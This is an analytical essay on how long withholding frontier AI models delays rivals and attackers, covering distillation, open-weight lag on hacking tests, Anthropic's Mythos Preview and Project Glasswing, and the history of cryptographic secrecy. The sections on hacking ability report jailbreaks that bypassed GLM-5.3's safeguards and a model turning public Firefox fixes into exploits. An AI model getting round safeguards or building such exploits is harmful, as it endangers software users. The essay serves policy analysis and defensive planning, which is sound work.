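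Of the ways a new model helps rivals, distillation is the only one a developer can prevent by withholding the model. If OpenAI announces a new ability but gives nobody access, rivals still have a reason to invest and keep searching, but they have no answers from the model to train on.

### From o1 to R1

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely available model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The company also published graphs showing that o1 did better with more computing power, both in training and when answering. It kept the training details secret and hid the raw reasoning from users.

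Ten weeks after OpenAI released its o1 preview, DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model online, and Alibaba published one about a week later. On January 20, 2025, 130 days after the o1 preview, DeepSeek released the weights of R1 and a paper describing how it had trained the model. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1.

This seems to be an example of premise 2. OpenAI's graphs gave rivals a reason to spend heavily on reasoning models, and the mention of reinforcement learning narrowed the range of methods to try. In its paper, DeepSeek credits o1 with being first to get better results from longer reasoning. But in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement learning technique it used for R1. It might well have built something like R1 without o1's example, though nobody can say how much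 later.

DeepSeek could not work out exactly what to do just from knowing that o1 existed. According to its paper, it tried without success to score every step of the reasoning instead of just the final answer, and to search through a tree of possible steps, as Go programs search through possible moves.

Distilling OpenAI's models may have saved DeepSeek some work, but it was probably not what made R1 possible. Many people suspected at the time that DeepSeek had simply done this, and OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of it. DeepSeek later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning but accepted that the web pages in its training data may have included text written by OpenAI's models. Because o1's raw reasoning was hidden, DeepSeek could not have collected it just by asking questions. DeepSeek also trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first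 showing it any worked solutions, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The events of October 2026 make it easier to tell independent discovery from help, because one of the developers involved has said when it made its discovery. They concern 3-SAT, a puzzle with a number of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets all the conditions. With $n$ variables there are $2^n$ choices, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all.

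3-SAT can be solved faster than by trying every assignment of true and false to its $n$ variables, but computer scientists suspected that the improvement had a limit. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that there is some constant $c > 0$ such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes how OpenAI refuted it. OpenAI's algorithm takes time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, multiplied by a much smaller factor. As $n$ grows, the exponent shrinks as a fraction of $n$, so it eventually drops below $cn$ for any constant $c > 0$.

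OpenAI announced the result on Monday, October 26. Anthropic released its own refutation later, and AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported that both announcements came that Monday. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16, with no human input.

If that date is right, Anthropic's model finished ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so the announcement cannot have helped it. This is good evidence of independent discovery. The date comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in claiming credit, but a developer would find it hard to produce a long paper and a computer-checked proof from scratch in an evening. OpenAI dated its manuscript October 25, which does not settle which company's model made the discovery first.

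Anthropic may still have had some more general existence knowledge. OpenAI had posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts on October 6, and Fortnow highlighted several famous results in theoretical computer science among them, including a proof of the unique games conjecture. Anyone at Anthropic who doubted that a model could settle a major question in this field had ten days to reconsider. The manuscripts could have led Anthropic to try harder problems or to spend more on them. Anthropic's brief account of the discovery does not explain why it gave the model this problem.

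The two discoveries may also have had a common cause. Both companies had very strong models trained on much the same published research, and both were using them on famous open problems. When two companies' models become capable enough at about the same time, their discoveries are likely to come close together even if neither company knows what the other is doing. This matters more for premise 3 than whether either company heard about the other's work, because it means that keeping a finding quiet does little to stop an equally well-equipped rival.

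Others benefited once the proofs were public. By October 28, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports another, which appeared a month after the announcements. These people could read the full proofs, so their results can't be credited only to knowing that a proof existed. They show how quickly experts can improve on a published method. To measure the effect of the news alone, OpenAI would have had to announce that the hypothesis was false, keep the proof secret, and wait to see how long others took to find one.

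Anthropic's paper also helps others estimate what a similar search would cost. Its model needed 14 million tokens of output to find the core algorithm, which would cost $350 at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. The figure may not include failed attempts, and Anthropic's internal model may be much more expensive to run, but a rival would now be unlikely to think that such a search must cost millions of dollars.

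Publishing the result also gave researchers more reason to look for fast algorithms for other problems. While they believed the hypothesis, they had reason to think that many of these algorithms could not exist. One such problem is to find a group of $k$ people in a large network who all know one another. If the hypothesis had been true, no algorithm could have done much better than the obvious method as $k$ grows. That reason for doubt is now gone, although Computational Complexity points out that the other problems may be just as hard as everyone thought.

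None of this work was dangerous. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions, far more than any computer could store. The companies therefore had no security reason to hide the proofs, and plenty of people were free to work on them. An attack on a real system would attract different and perhaps fewer people, who would be less willing to share what they found.

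Even a complete proof can take time to understand. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the new manuscripts as raw research data, and the company asked outside experts to organise groups to study them. Someone who wants to use a finding to do harm must understand it well enough to make it work, though they may not need to understand it as thoroughly.

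### Why so few countries have nuclear weapons

Everyone has known since August 1945 that nuclear weapons are possible, but only nine countries have them. If the containment argument were right, it seems there would be many more.

The news of Hiroshima had the effects that premise 2 describes. Soviet spies had been reporting on the American project for years, but Stalin gave the Soviet bomb top priority only after Hiroshima, and two weeks later he set up a special committee with broad powers to build it. In Bostrom's terms, the news was mainly an attention hazard, since Soviet leaders already had the idea and much of the data. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

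There is also some evidence that news alone can help scientists. In August 1945 the British were holding ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recording their conversations. When the scientists heard about Hiroshima, some did not believe it at first, and the physicist Werner Heisenberg greatly overestimated how much uranium a bomb would need. About a week later he gave the others a lecture in which he explained roughly correctly how the bomb worked. Historians disagree about how much Heisenberg had known before, but news reports seem to have been enough to make him redo the calculation, which he then got nearly right.

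Designing a nuclear bomb is much easier than obtaining the material for it. Between 1964 and 1967, the US government paid a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb using only public information, and they produced a credible design. Building it would have required plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope a bomb needs, and separating it takes large, costly plants. The wartime American project spent over 80% of its budget on the sites that produced plutonium and enriched uranium, and only about 4% on the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs.

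In the earlier example, the news has raised the odds that a bomb is possible to 100%, but the cost may have gone from 20 to 500. Many countries cannot afford it. Others, such as Japan and Germany, have the money and the engineers, but they have signed a treaty not to build nuclear weapons and rely on American protection. Inspectors track nuclear material, which makes it harder to start a weapons program in secret. So premise 2 is true of nuclear weapons, but premise 3 is false for most countries, and the word "anyway" in the conclusion is wrong for several of the rest.

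### Scarce inputs in AI

Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, because most organisations cannot get enough of it to train a leading model. The largest developers are still buying more, and Bengio and colleagues report that these developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them, so governments can restrict the supply. The United States has limited sales of such chips to China since 2022.

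But chips are much easier to get than uranium. Businesses buy them by the million for ordinary purposes and rent them out by the hour. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 chips of a type that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. The amount of computing needed to train a language model of a given ability also halves about every eight months, according to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research group. At that rate, a training run costing $200 million today would cost about $3 million in four years, even if chips got no cheaper. Enriching uranium has also become easier since 1945, but much more slowly.

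The bigger difference is that weights can be copied. A country that wants a second bomb has to produce more fissile material, and an ally that receives its designs still needs its own supply. Once one developer has paid for the computing power to train a model and published the weights, everyone else can have the model without paying for the training. The need for computing power can therefore limit how many groups build a model, but others can still get it unless every group that builds it keeps the weights private.

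Skilled staff are scarce too, and they know things that never appear in papers, such as which promising ideas failed. A rival that hires them gets this knowledge at once, however secret the developer's documents are. Nuclear programmes have also gained from recruiting foreign scientists, but they still needed a uranium plant, whereas a rival AI company often already has the chips.

Human skill may matter less for discoveries that a model makes, such as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Anthropic's model found the core of its proof without help, and almost anyone with access to that model could presumably have asked it the same question. The main constraint was access to the model. If that is also true of the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026, the number of people who can find them will depend largely on how many have a good enough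 model and whether its safeguards block that use.

Bostrom suggests that a country doing military research may be unable to stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals, because its secrets leak faster the further ahead it gets. If so, developing weapons faster would give everyone more destructive weapons sooner without increasing the leader's advantage. He thinks a country that is already well ahead may do better to slow down than to make a discovery and try to keep it secret.

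## How much time withholding buys, and how it was used

AI developers catch up with one another much faster than countries have built nuclear weapons. In 2026 the best open-weight models were between two and seven months behind the best closed ones, depending on who measured the lag and how. When Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview that April, defenders had about five to seven months before anyone could download a model with similar hacking ability. They found thousands of serious software flaws in that time, but fixing them went much more slowly.

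### How to measure a lag

Researchers measure a capability lag by giving two groups of models the same tests and comparing when each group first reached a given score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published on November 4, 2026, scored 337. The first publicly available closed model to score that high was Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released on September 1, so the lag was 64 days.

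By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on the same date. It scored 323, a level Fable 5 had reached when it launched on June 9.

The lag of open-weight models grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better one, and then it drops. The lag on the day the weights come out is the one that matters to defenders preparing for a particular capability, because from then on attackers can use the model without safeguards. On their release days, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 and Ergo was 175.

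Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on a general index that combines many tests. The lag averaged four months over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, but this figure depends on what counts as catching up. Test scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open-weight model came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI had required a higher score outright, the average would have been six months.

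### Lags in hacking ability

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on two kinds of hacking test. The first consisted of 70 short tasks, such as breaking into a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The easiest 18 suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight called for more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier, in February.

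The second test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025, so the lag on this test was nearly seven months. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released in the first nine months of 2025, and the lag on both tests was at the short end of that range or below it.

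The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was five months behind on the short tasks, cost $0.28 per task, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker could make about 45 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, which might make up for some lack of skill.

On Epoch AI's separate index for hacking, the best open-weight model in October was Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3, which scored 160 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It fell between GPT-5.4, which came out in March and scored 157, and GPT-5.5, which came out in April and scored 162. Epoch AI therefore estimated the lag of open-weight models at six to seven months. The lag would have been about seven weeks shorter if measured at the end of August, when Z.ai published the weights.

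AISI ran another comparison in December, this time on new simulated networks with stronger security. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) describes Kimi as the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of the network, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, one extra success is not evidence that Kimi is better. Moonshot published Kimi's weights 148 days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5, a lag of just under five months.

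*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test. AISI did not need to do this for Kimi, which refused none of the tasks. Each successful attack with Kimi cost about $42.

### Why the figures differ

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 by December 3 |
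| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon's Ergo | 175 days when the weights came out, 177 by December 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, 70 short tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, 32-step attack | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Hacking, many tests combined | 6 to 7 months |
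| AISI, December 2026 | Hacking, new simulated networks | Just under 5 months |

How far behind a model appears to be depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind on the general index that Raschka used when it was published. But in a joint British and American study of its hacking ability, K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). NIST, the US standards agency, reported that K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

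A single test can also make a model look closer to the best models than it is. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, higher than Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CyberGym gives a model a description of a known flaw and asks it to crash the program. The best models now score close to the maximum, so the test no longer separates them well. On Epoch AI's combined index, GLM-5.3 was behind Mythos Preview, which is older than Fable 5.

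Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Z.ai's description of *GLM-5.3*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training, which more than doubled its scores on exploitation tests. Z.ai announced it only about two months after GLM-5.2. A developer that concentrates on hacking can evidently catch up much faster at hacking than its general scores would suggest.

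Results also depend on how hard the testers try. AISI did not adjust its setup to suit the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Iozzo's *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* found that open-weight models did worse than Claude Opus on harder programs, but that a good harness (the software that gives a model tools and directs its work) closed most of the gap. An attacker using an open-weight model with a good harness may therefore be closer to the closed models than the published figures imply, unless the closed models gain as much from the same tools.

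Most of these comparisons use the best publicly available closed models, although developers may have had better ones for months. The lag would be longer if it were measured from the day a developer first had the capability. Defenders can use that extra time only if they know about the capability, so a developer that finishes a dangerous model and keeps quiet for three months deprives others of three months to prepare.

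It isn't clear whether lags are getting shorter. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras and finds that open models took half as long to catch up in each new era, but that is only two halvings. Epoch AI's average lag for general ability rose from three months between 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026. AISI found in December that the lag in hacking had stayed about the same since July.

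Cloutier and colleagues also describe a cycle in which one company gets ahead with a new technique, and the others work out what it did, helped by distillation, and catch up. If they are right, the lag should be longest just after a company achieves something new, which is also when it is most likely to consider withholding the model.

### The first rival and everyone else

A developer's nearest competitor can catch up long before an open-weight model does. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). No earlier model had completed it. Axios concluded that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing faster than expected.

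That was partly because AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. Shah (2026) reported in May, in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, that the version Anthropic's partners were using completed the attack in six of ten attempts and completed a second simulation that no model had finished before. OpenAI had come close within weeks but had not caught up.

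GPT-5.5 ended Anthropic's monopoly, but because it is also a hosted model, it did not give attackers unrestricted use of the capability. They get that only when someone publishes or steals a comparable model's weights.

Even then, not everyone can run the model at home. Shortly after Anthropic's announcement, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert guessed that Mythos Preview might have about 8 trillion weights. Lambert estimated in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that running a model of that size would take around 100 specialised processors and cost about $10,000 a day. That made it reasonable to expect few attackers to benefit, but GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview with only 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Attackers can also rent processors instead of buying them, or pay a hosting company for each request.

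Anyone who wanted to run such a model on a home computer would have to wait longer. Research summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would run on such a card by about April 2027. It could take longer, though, because shrinking a model may hurt its performance more on a 32-step attack than on ordinary test questions.

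### What Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced its programme for defenders, reports that the model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to process video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

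Anthropic picked these examples, so they show the model at its best. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathers about fifteen hacking tests and compares the model's results with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

Most of those tests measure how well a model can exploit flaws. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was a great advance at finding them. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just offered its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if as much had been spent on running them. Mythos Preview also examined curl, a data-transfer program whose maintainers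 had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools.

Attackers could already use other models to find flaws. Anthropic mainly withheld a better way to turn those flaws into working attacks. Defenders benefit from the same ability, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves them from investigating false alarms.

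### Who got access

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview free to organisations that could use it to secure important software. Eleven joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others got access. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, thought this left important gaps. Its *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* points out that the known participants were mostly large technology companies. The programme did not appear to include the main manufacturers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, whose products run power grids and water plants. Volunteers who maintain open-source software had less money to search for flaws than the companies that depend on their work, and Mythos Preview cost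 about five times as much to use as Opus 4.6.

Anthropic responded to some of this on June 2 with *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which describes adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water, healthcare and hardware. In October the company introduced three levels of access that security professionals could apply for.

Z.ai used the restrictions as an argument for publishing GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported that the company said advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not controlled by a few closed developers. Small teams did gain from the release, but attackers got the same model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They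 work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but the general result is not surprising, because people can strip the safeguards from any open-weight model.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic published the first results of Project Glasswing on May 22 in a progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000-plus flaws the partners had fixed.

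It gave more detail about open-source software, where it had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 projects. The numbers fell sharply at each stage:

- The model reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical.
- Reviewers, most of them at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 were real and confirmed that 1,094 were high or critical.
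- Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, some of them without a full review because the maintainers preferred it that way.
- Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530.

That is about 14%. It was still early, since Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. The true share may also have been higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview was adding work to an already overloaded system, and the company still had another 827 confirmed flaws of similar severity to report.

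Fixing flaws takes longer because people still do much of the work. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to design a fix that doesn't break anything else. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to fix on average. Maintainers were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

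Companies that own their code can fix flaws faster. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100, mostly without having to persuade anyone else to accept the changes.

A fix protects people only once they have installed it. IAPS cites a 2024 survey in which only 15% of organisations running industrial systems installed fixes at least once a month. Many were short of staff or had to keep their machines running. Some old equipment will never get a fix because its manufacturer no longer supports it.

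Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while. Firefox is open source, so anyone can read a correction in its code before Mozilla sends the update to users, and use it to find the flaw. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 try this. It produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Loading a web page would have been enough to let an attacker read a victim's files and steal saved passwords. Mozilla was among the quickest to fix the flaws Mythos Preview found, so slower organisations are probably more exposed.

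### How long the head start lasted

In spring 2026, IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones. It added that lag to each model's release date and predicted that rivals could match Opus 4.6 by September and Mythos Preview by November, or sooner. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months.

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks in June, three months earlier than IAPS had predicted, though it was still behind on the 32-step attack. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. It was therefore premature to conclude that the head start was over, as some people did. Uren (2026), for example, wrote on June 26 that progress in open-weight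 models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot.

The date when an open-weight model first matched Mythos Preview depends on the test. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that similarly capable models "have now arrived", referring to GLM-5.3. Z.ai had published that model's weights less than five months after Mythos Preview was announced in April. On Epoch AI's index, however, GLM-5.3 was still slightly behind Mythos Preview, at 160 against 165. The case for Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger, since it matched Mythos 5, which is modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, just under seven months after the Mythos Preview announcement and in the month IAPS had predicted.

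Withholding Mythos Preview kept its level of ability away from most attackers for five to seven months. If Anthropic had sold access in April, when it considered its safeguards too weak, some attackers could have started using the model at once. In June, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with stronger safeguards. Withholding Mythos Preview may also have slowed rivals slightly by preventing them from distilling it.

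### Is a delay of 6 to 18 months long enough?

Open-weight models usually reproduce a closed developer's capability 6 to 18 months later. Lambert called this lag a blessing because it leaves time to see what the newest models can do, while keeping open-weight models good enough to be useful. Open-weight models also let outsiders judge the danger for themselves. Otherwise the whole world would have to rely on one private company to decide how secure its infrastructure is, which Lambert thinks cannot last.

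Lambert expected the best open-weight models to fall further behind in general ability but was less sure they would in hacking, since developers can learn a lot about programming from public code. That doubt was justified, because the actual delay was at or below the bottom of the 6-to-18-month range. Lambert also asked how much of the most important software people could fix with a few months of private access to Mythos Preview, and which flaws nobody would ever fix.

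The main objection to Lambert's view is that defenders find flaws much faster than they fix them, so even 18 months may be too short. By Anthropic's count in May, nearly 1,300 serious flaws it had found in open-source software were still unfixed, about 17 times as many as maintainers had fixed. Maintainers had not yet heard about most of the unfixed flaws and had only recently heard about some of the others. Many of Anthropic's partners now use Mythos Preview to write fixes as well as find flaws. But better models will also find more flaws, so a longer delay would achieve little unless defenders become much faster at fixing them.

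A delay can be worthwhile even if defenders do not fix everything. A flaw in Firefox affects about 200 million users, most of whom will receive the fix in an ordinary update, so giving Mozilla a few months' warning can protect a great many people. The same few months help much less for a hospital that cannot take its systems offline, or a volunteer who already has more bug reports than they can handle. Both can still use the time for precautions that do not depend on a particular fix, such as requiring a second form of identification at login and keeping records that help detect break-ins. The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on who gets access and whether they have the staff to act on what they learn.

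Defenders also have to prepare for the next models. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete the hardest of AISI's new simulations, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already done so, as Martin reported. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that during 2027 open-weight models will match the best closed models of late 2026.

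## What secrecy achieved in cryptography

AI companies have withheld models for only a few years, but intelligence agencies have kept discoveries about codes secret for much longer. Enough of that history is now public to show how long some of the secrets lasted and what ended them. In 2026 AI companies began making discoveries about codes too, publishing some and withholding others.

A cipher is a method of scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key, usually a long number, can read it. In a traditional cipher the sender and receiver use the same key, so they have to share it secretly beforehand. In public-key encryption each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to them, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt those messages. Two people who have never met can therefore communicate securely. This works because some calculations are much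 easier to do than to undo. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product takes far longer.

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy captures it. If the enemy learns a secret design, the army has to replace every machine, whereas it can change a lost key the same day. Most civilian cryptographers now follow Kerckhoffs's principle by publishing their designs and keeping only the keys secret. The principle is about designs, so it doesn't settle whether someone who discovers an attack should publish it.

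### Public-key encryption, discovered twice

Armed forces used to deliver keys to every unit by hand, which was slow and expensive. James Ellis, an engineer at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, was working on this problem in 1969. He had read a wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories about protecting phone calls by having the receiver add noise to the line and then subtract it. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, even though the speakers had shared no secret beforehand. In January 1970 Ellis wrote an internal paper showing that written messages could in principle also be protected without a shared secret, but he could not find a calculation that made it practical.

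For almost four years Ellis's colleagues knew that a method could exist but failed to find one. In November 1973 one of them described the problem to Clifford Cocks, a 22-year-old mathematician who had recently joined them, and Cocks solved it in about half an hour using large prime numbers. Soon afterwards Malcolm Williamson, who had been trying to find a mistake in the idea, worked out a different method that lets two people agree on a key over a line that others can hear. Knowing that a method could exist gave Cocks a clear problem to work on, but he also had a background in number theory that Ellis lacked.

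GCHQ kept all this secret. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford University, published the general idea along with what was essentially Williamson's method. The following spring Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at MIT, who had read that paper, found the method now called RSA after their initials, which is nearly the same as Cocks's. None of the five knew of GCHQ's work. Ellis's idea had stayed secret for just under seven years, Cocks's method for about three and a half, and Williamson's for less than three. GCHQ did not reveal its part until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

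Britain seems to have gained little from the secrecy. Computers in the early 1970s were too slow for GCHQ to make much use of the methods. Other governments had to wait a few more years for public-key encryption, but their computers would have been too slow as well. Meanwhile, MIT patented RSA, and RSA's inventors founded a company to sell it.

### An attack that stayed secret for 16 years

In 1974 researchers at IBM discovered a powerful attack, now called differential cryptanalysis, while designing the cipher that the US government later adopted as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). The attacker obtains the encrypted versions of many pairs of messages, where the two messages in each pair differ in a way the attacker has chosen. The differences between the encrypted versions look random if the cipher is good, but in a weaker cipher some turn up more often than others. Which ones turn up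 depends on the key, so with enough pairs the attacker can work out the key.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, already knew about the attack. IBM chose the tables inside DES to resist it. After talking to the NSA, the company kept its reasons secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that publishing the reasons would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers, and that this would have weakened the American lead in cryptography.

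Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, published the technique in 1990. They could break a version of DES with eight rounds of scrambling in a few minutes on a personal computer, but the full cipher has 16 rounds and was much harder to break. They also found that small changes to DES's tables usually weakened it. IBM's tables had been public since the 1970s and were in a sense a hint about the attack, but no outsider is known to have understood the hint before they understood the attack itself.

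Secrecy was more useful here than it had been for GCHQ. For 16 years American codebreakers had a technique that could have helped them read messages in other countries' ciphers, though no public record shows how often they did. People who designed ciphers without knowing about the technique could leave them vulnerable to it. In 1987 the Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL, and Biham and Shamir later broke its eight-round version with about 2,000 chosen messages. IBM had chosen the tables in DES to make the cipher stronger, but because the NSA would not explain them, many cryptographers thought the agency had hidden a weakness in them.

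### The leak of RC4

Rivest designed a fast cipher called RC4 in 1987, and his company sold software that used it while keeping the design a trade secret. The design stayed secret until September 1994, when someone anonymously sent the code to a mailing list for privacy activists, and it soon spread across the internet. Programmers who had bought the software compared its output with that of the leaked code and found that the two matched.

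Independent discovery played no part in this, because nobody is likely to invent exactly the same series of steps as RC4 by chance. Similarly, another company can build an equally good AI model, but it can get the same weights only by copying them. By contrast, other people can independently discover a mathematical method such as Cocks's.

RC4 went on to protect web browsing and Wi-Fi for years after the leak. The leak also let outsiders examine the design properly, and within about a year they had found a group of weak keys. In 2001 researchers published a practical attack on the way Wi-Fi used RC4, and in 2015 the body that sets internet standards banned it from secure web connections. If the company had published the design in 1987, outsiders would have had seven more years to find these problems before the cipher became so widespread.

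### Controls on publication and export

The US government also tried to control work it had not done itself. In 1978 it imposed secrecy orders on two inventors who had applied for patents on encryption devices. One was George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. After protests, the government withdrew both orders within months. In 1981 a committee of academics and an NSA lawyer proposed a compromise. Researchers would send papers to the agency before publication and consider its objections, but could publish anyway. Davida, who was on the committee, dissented.

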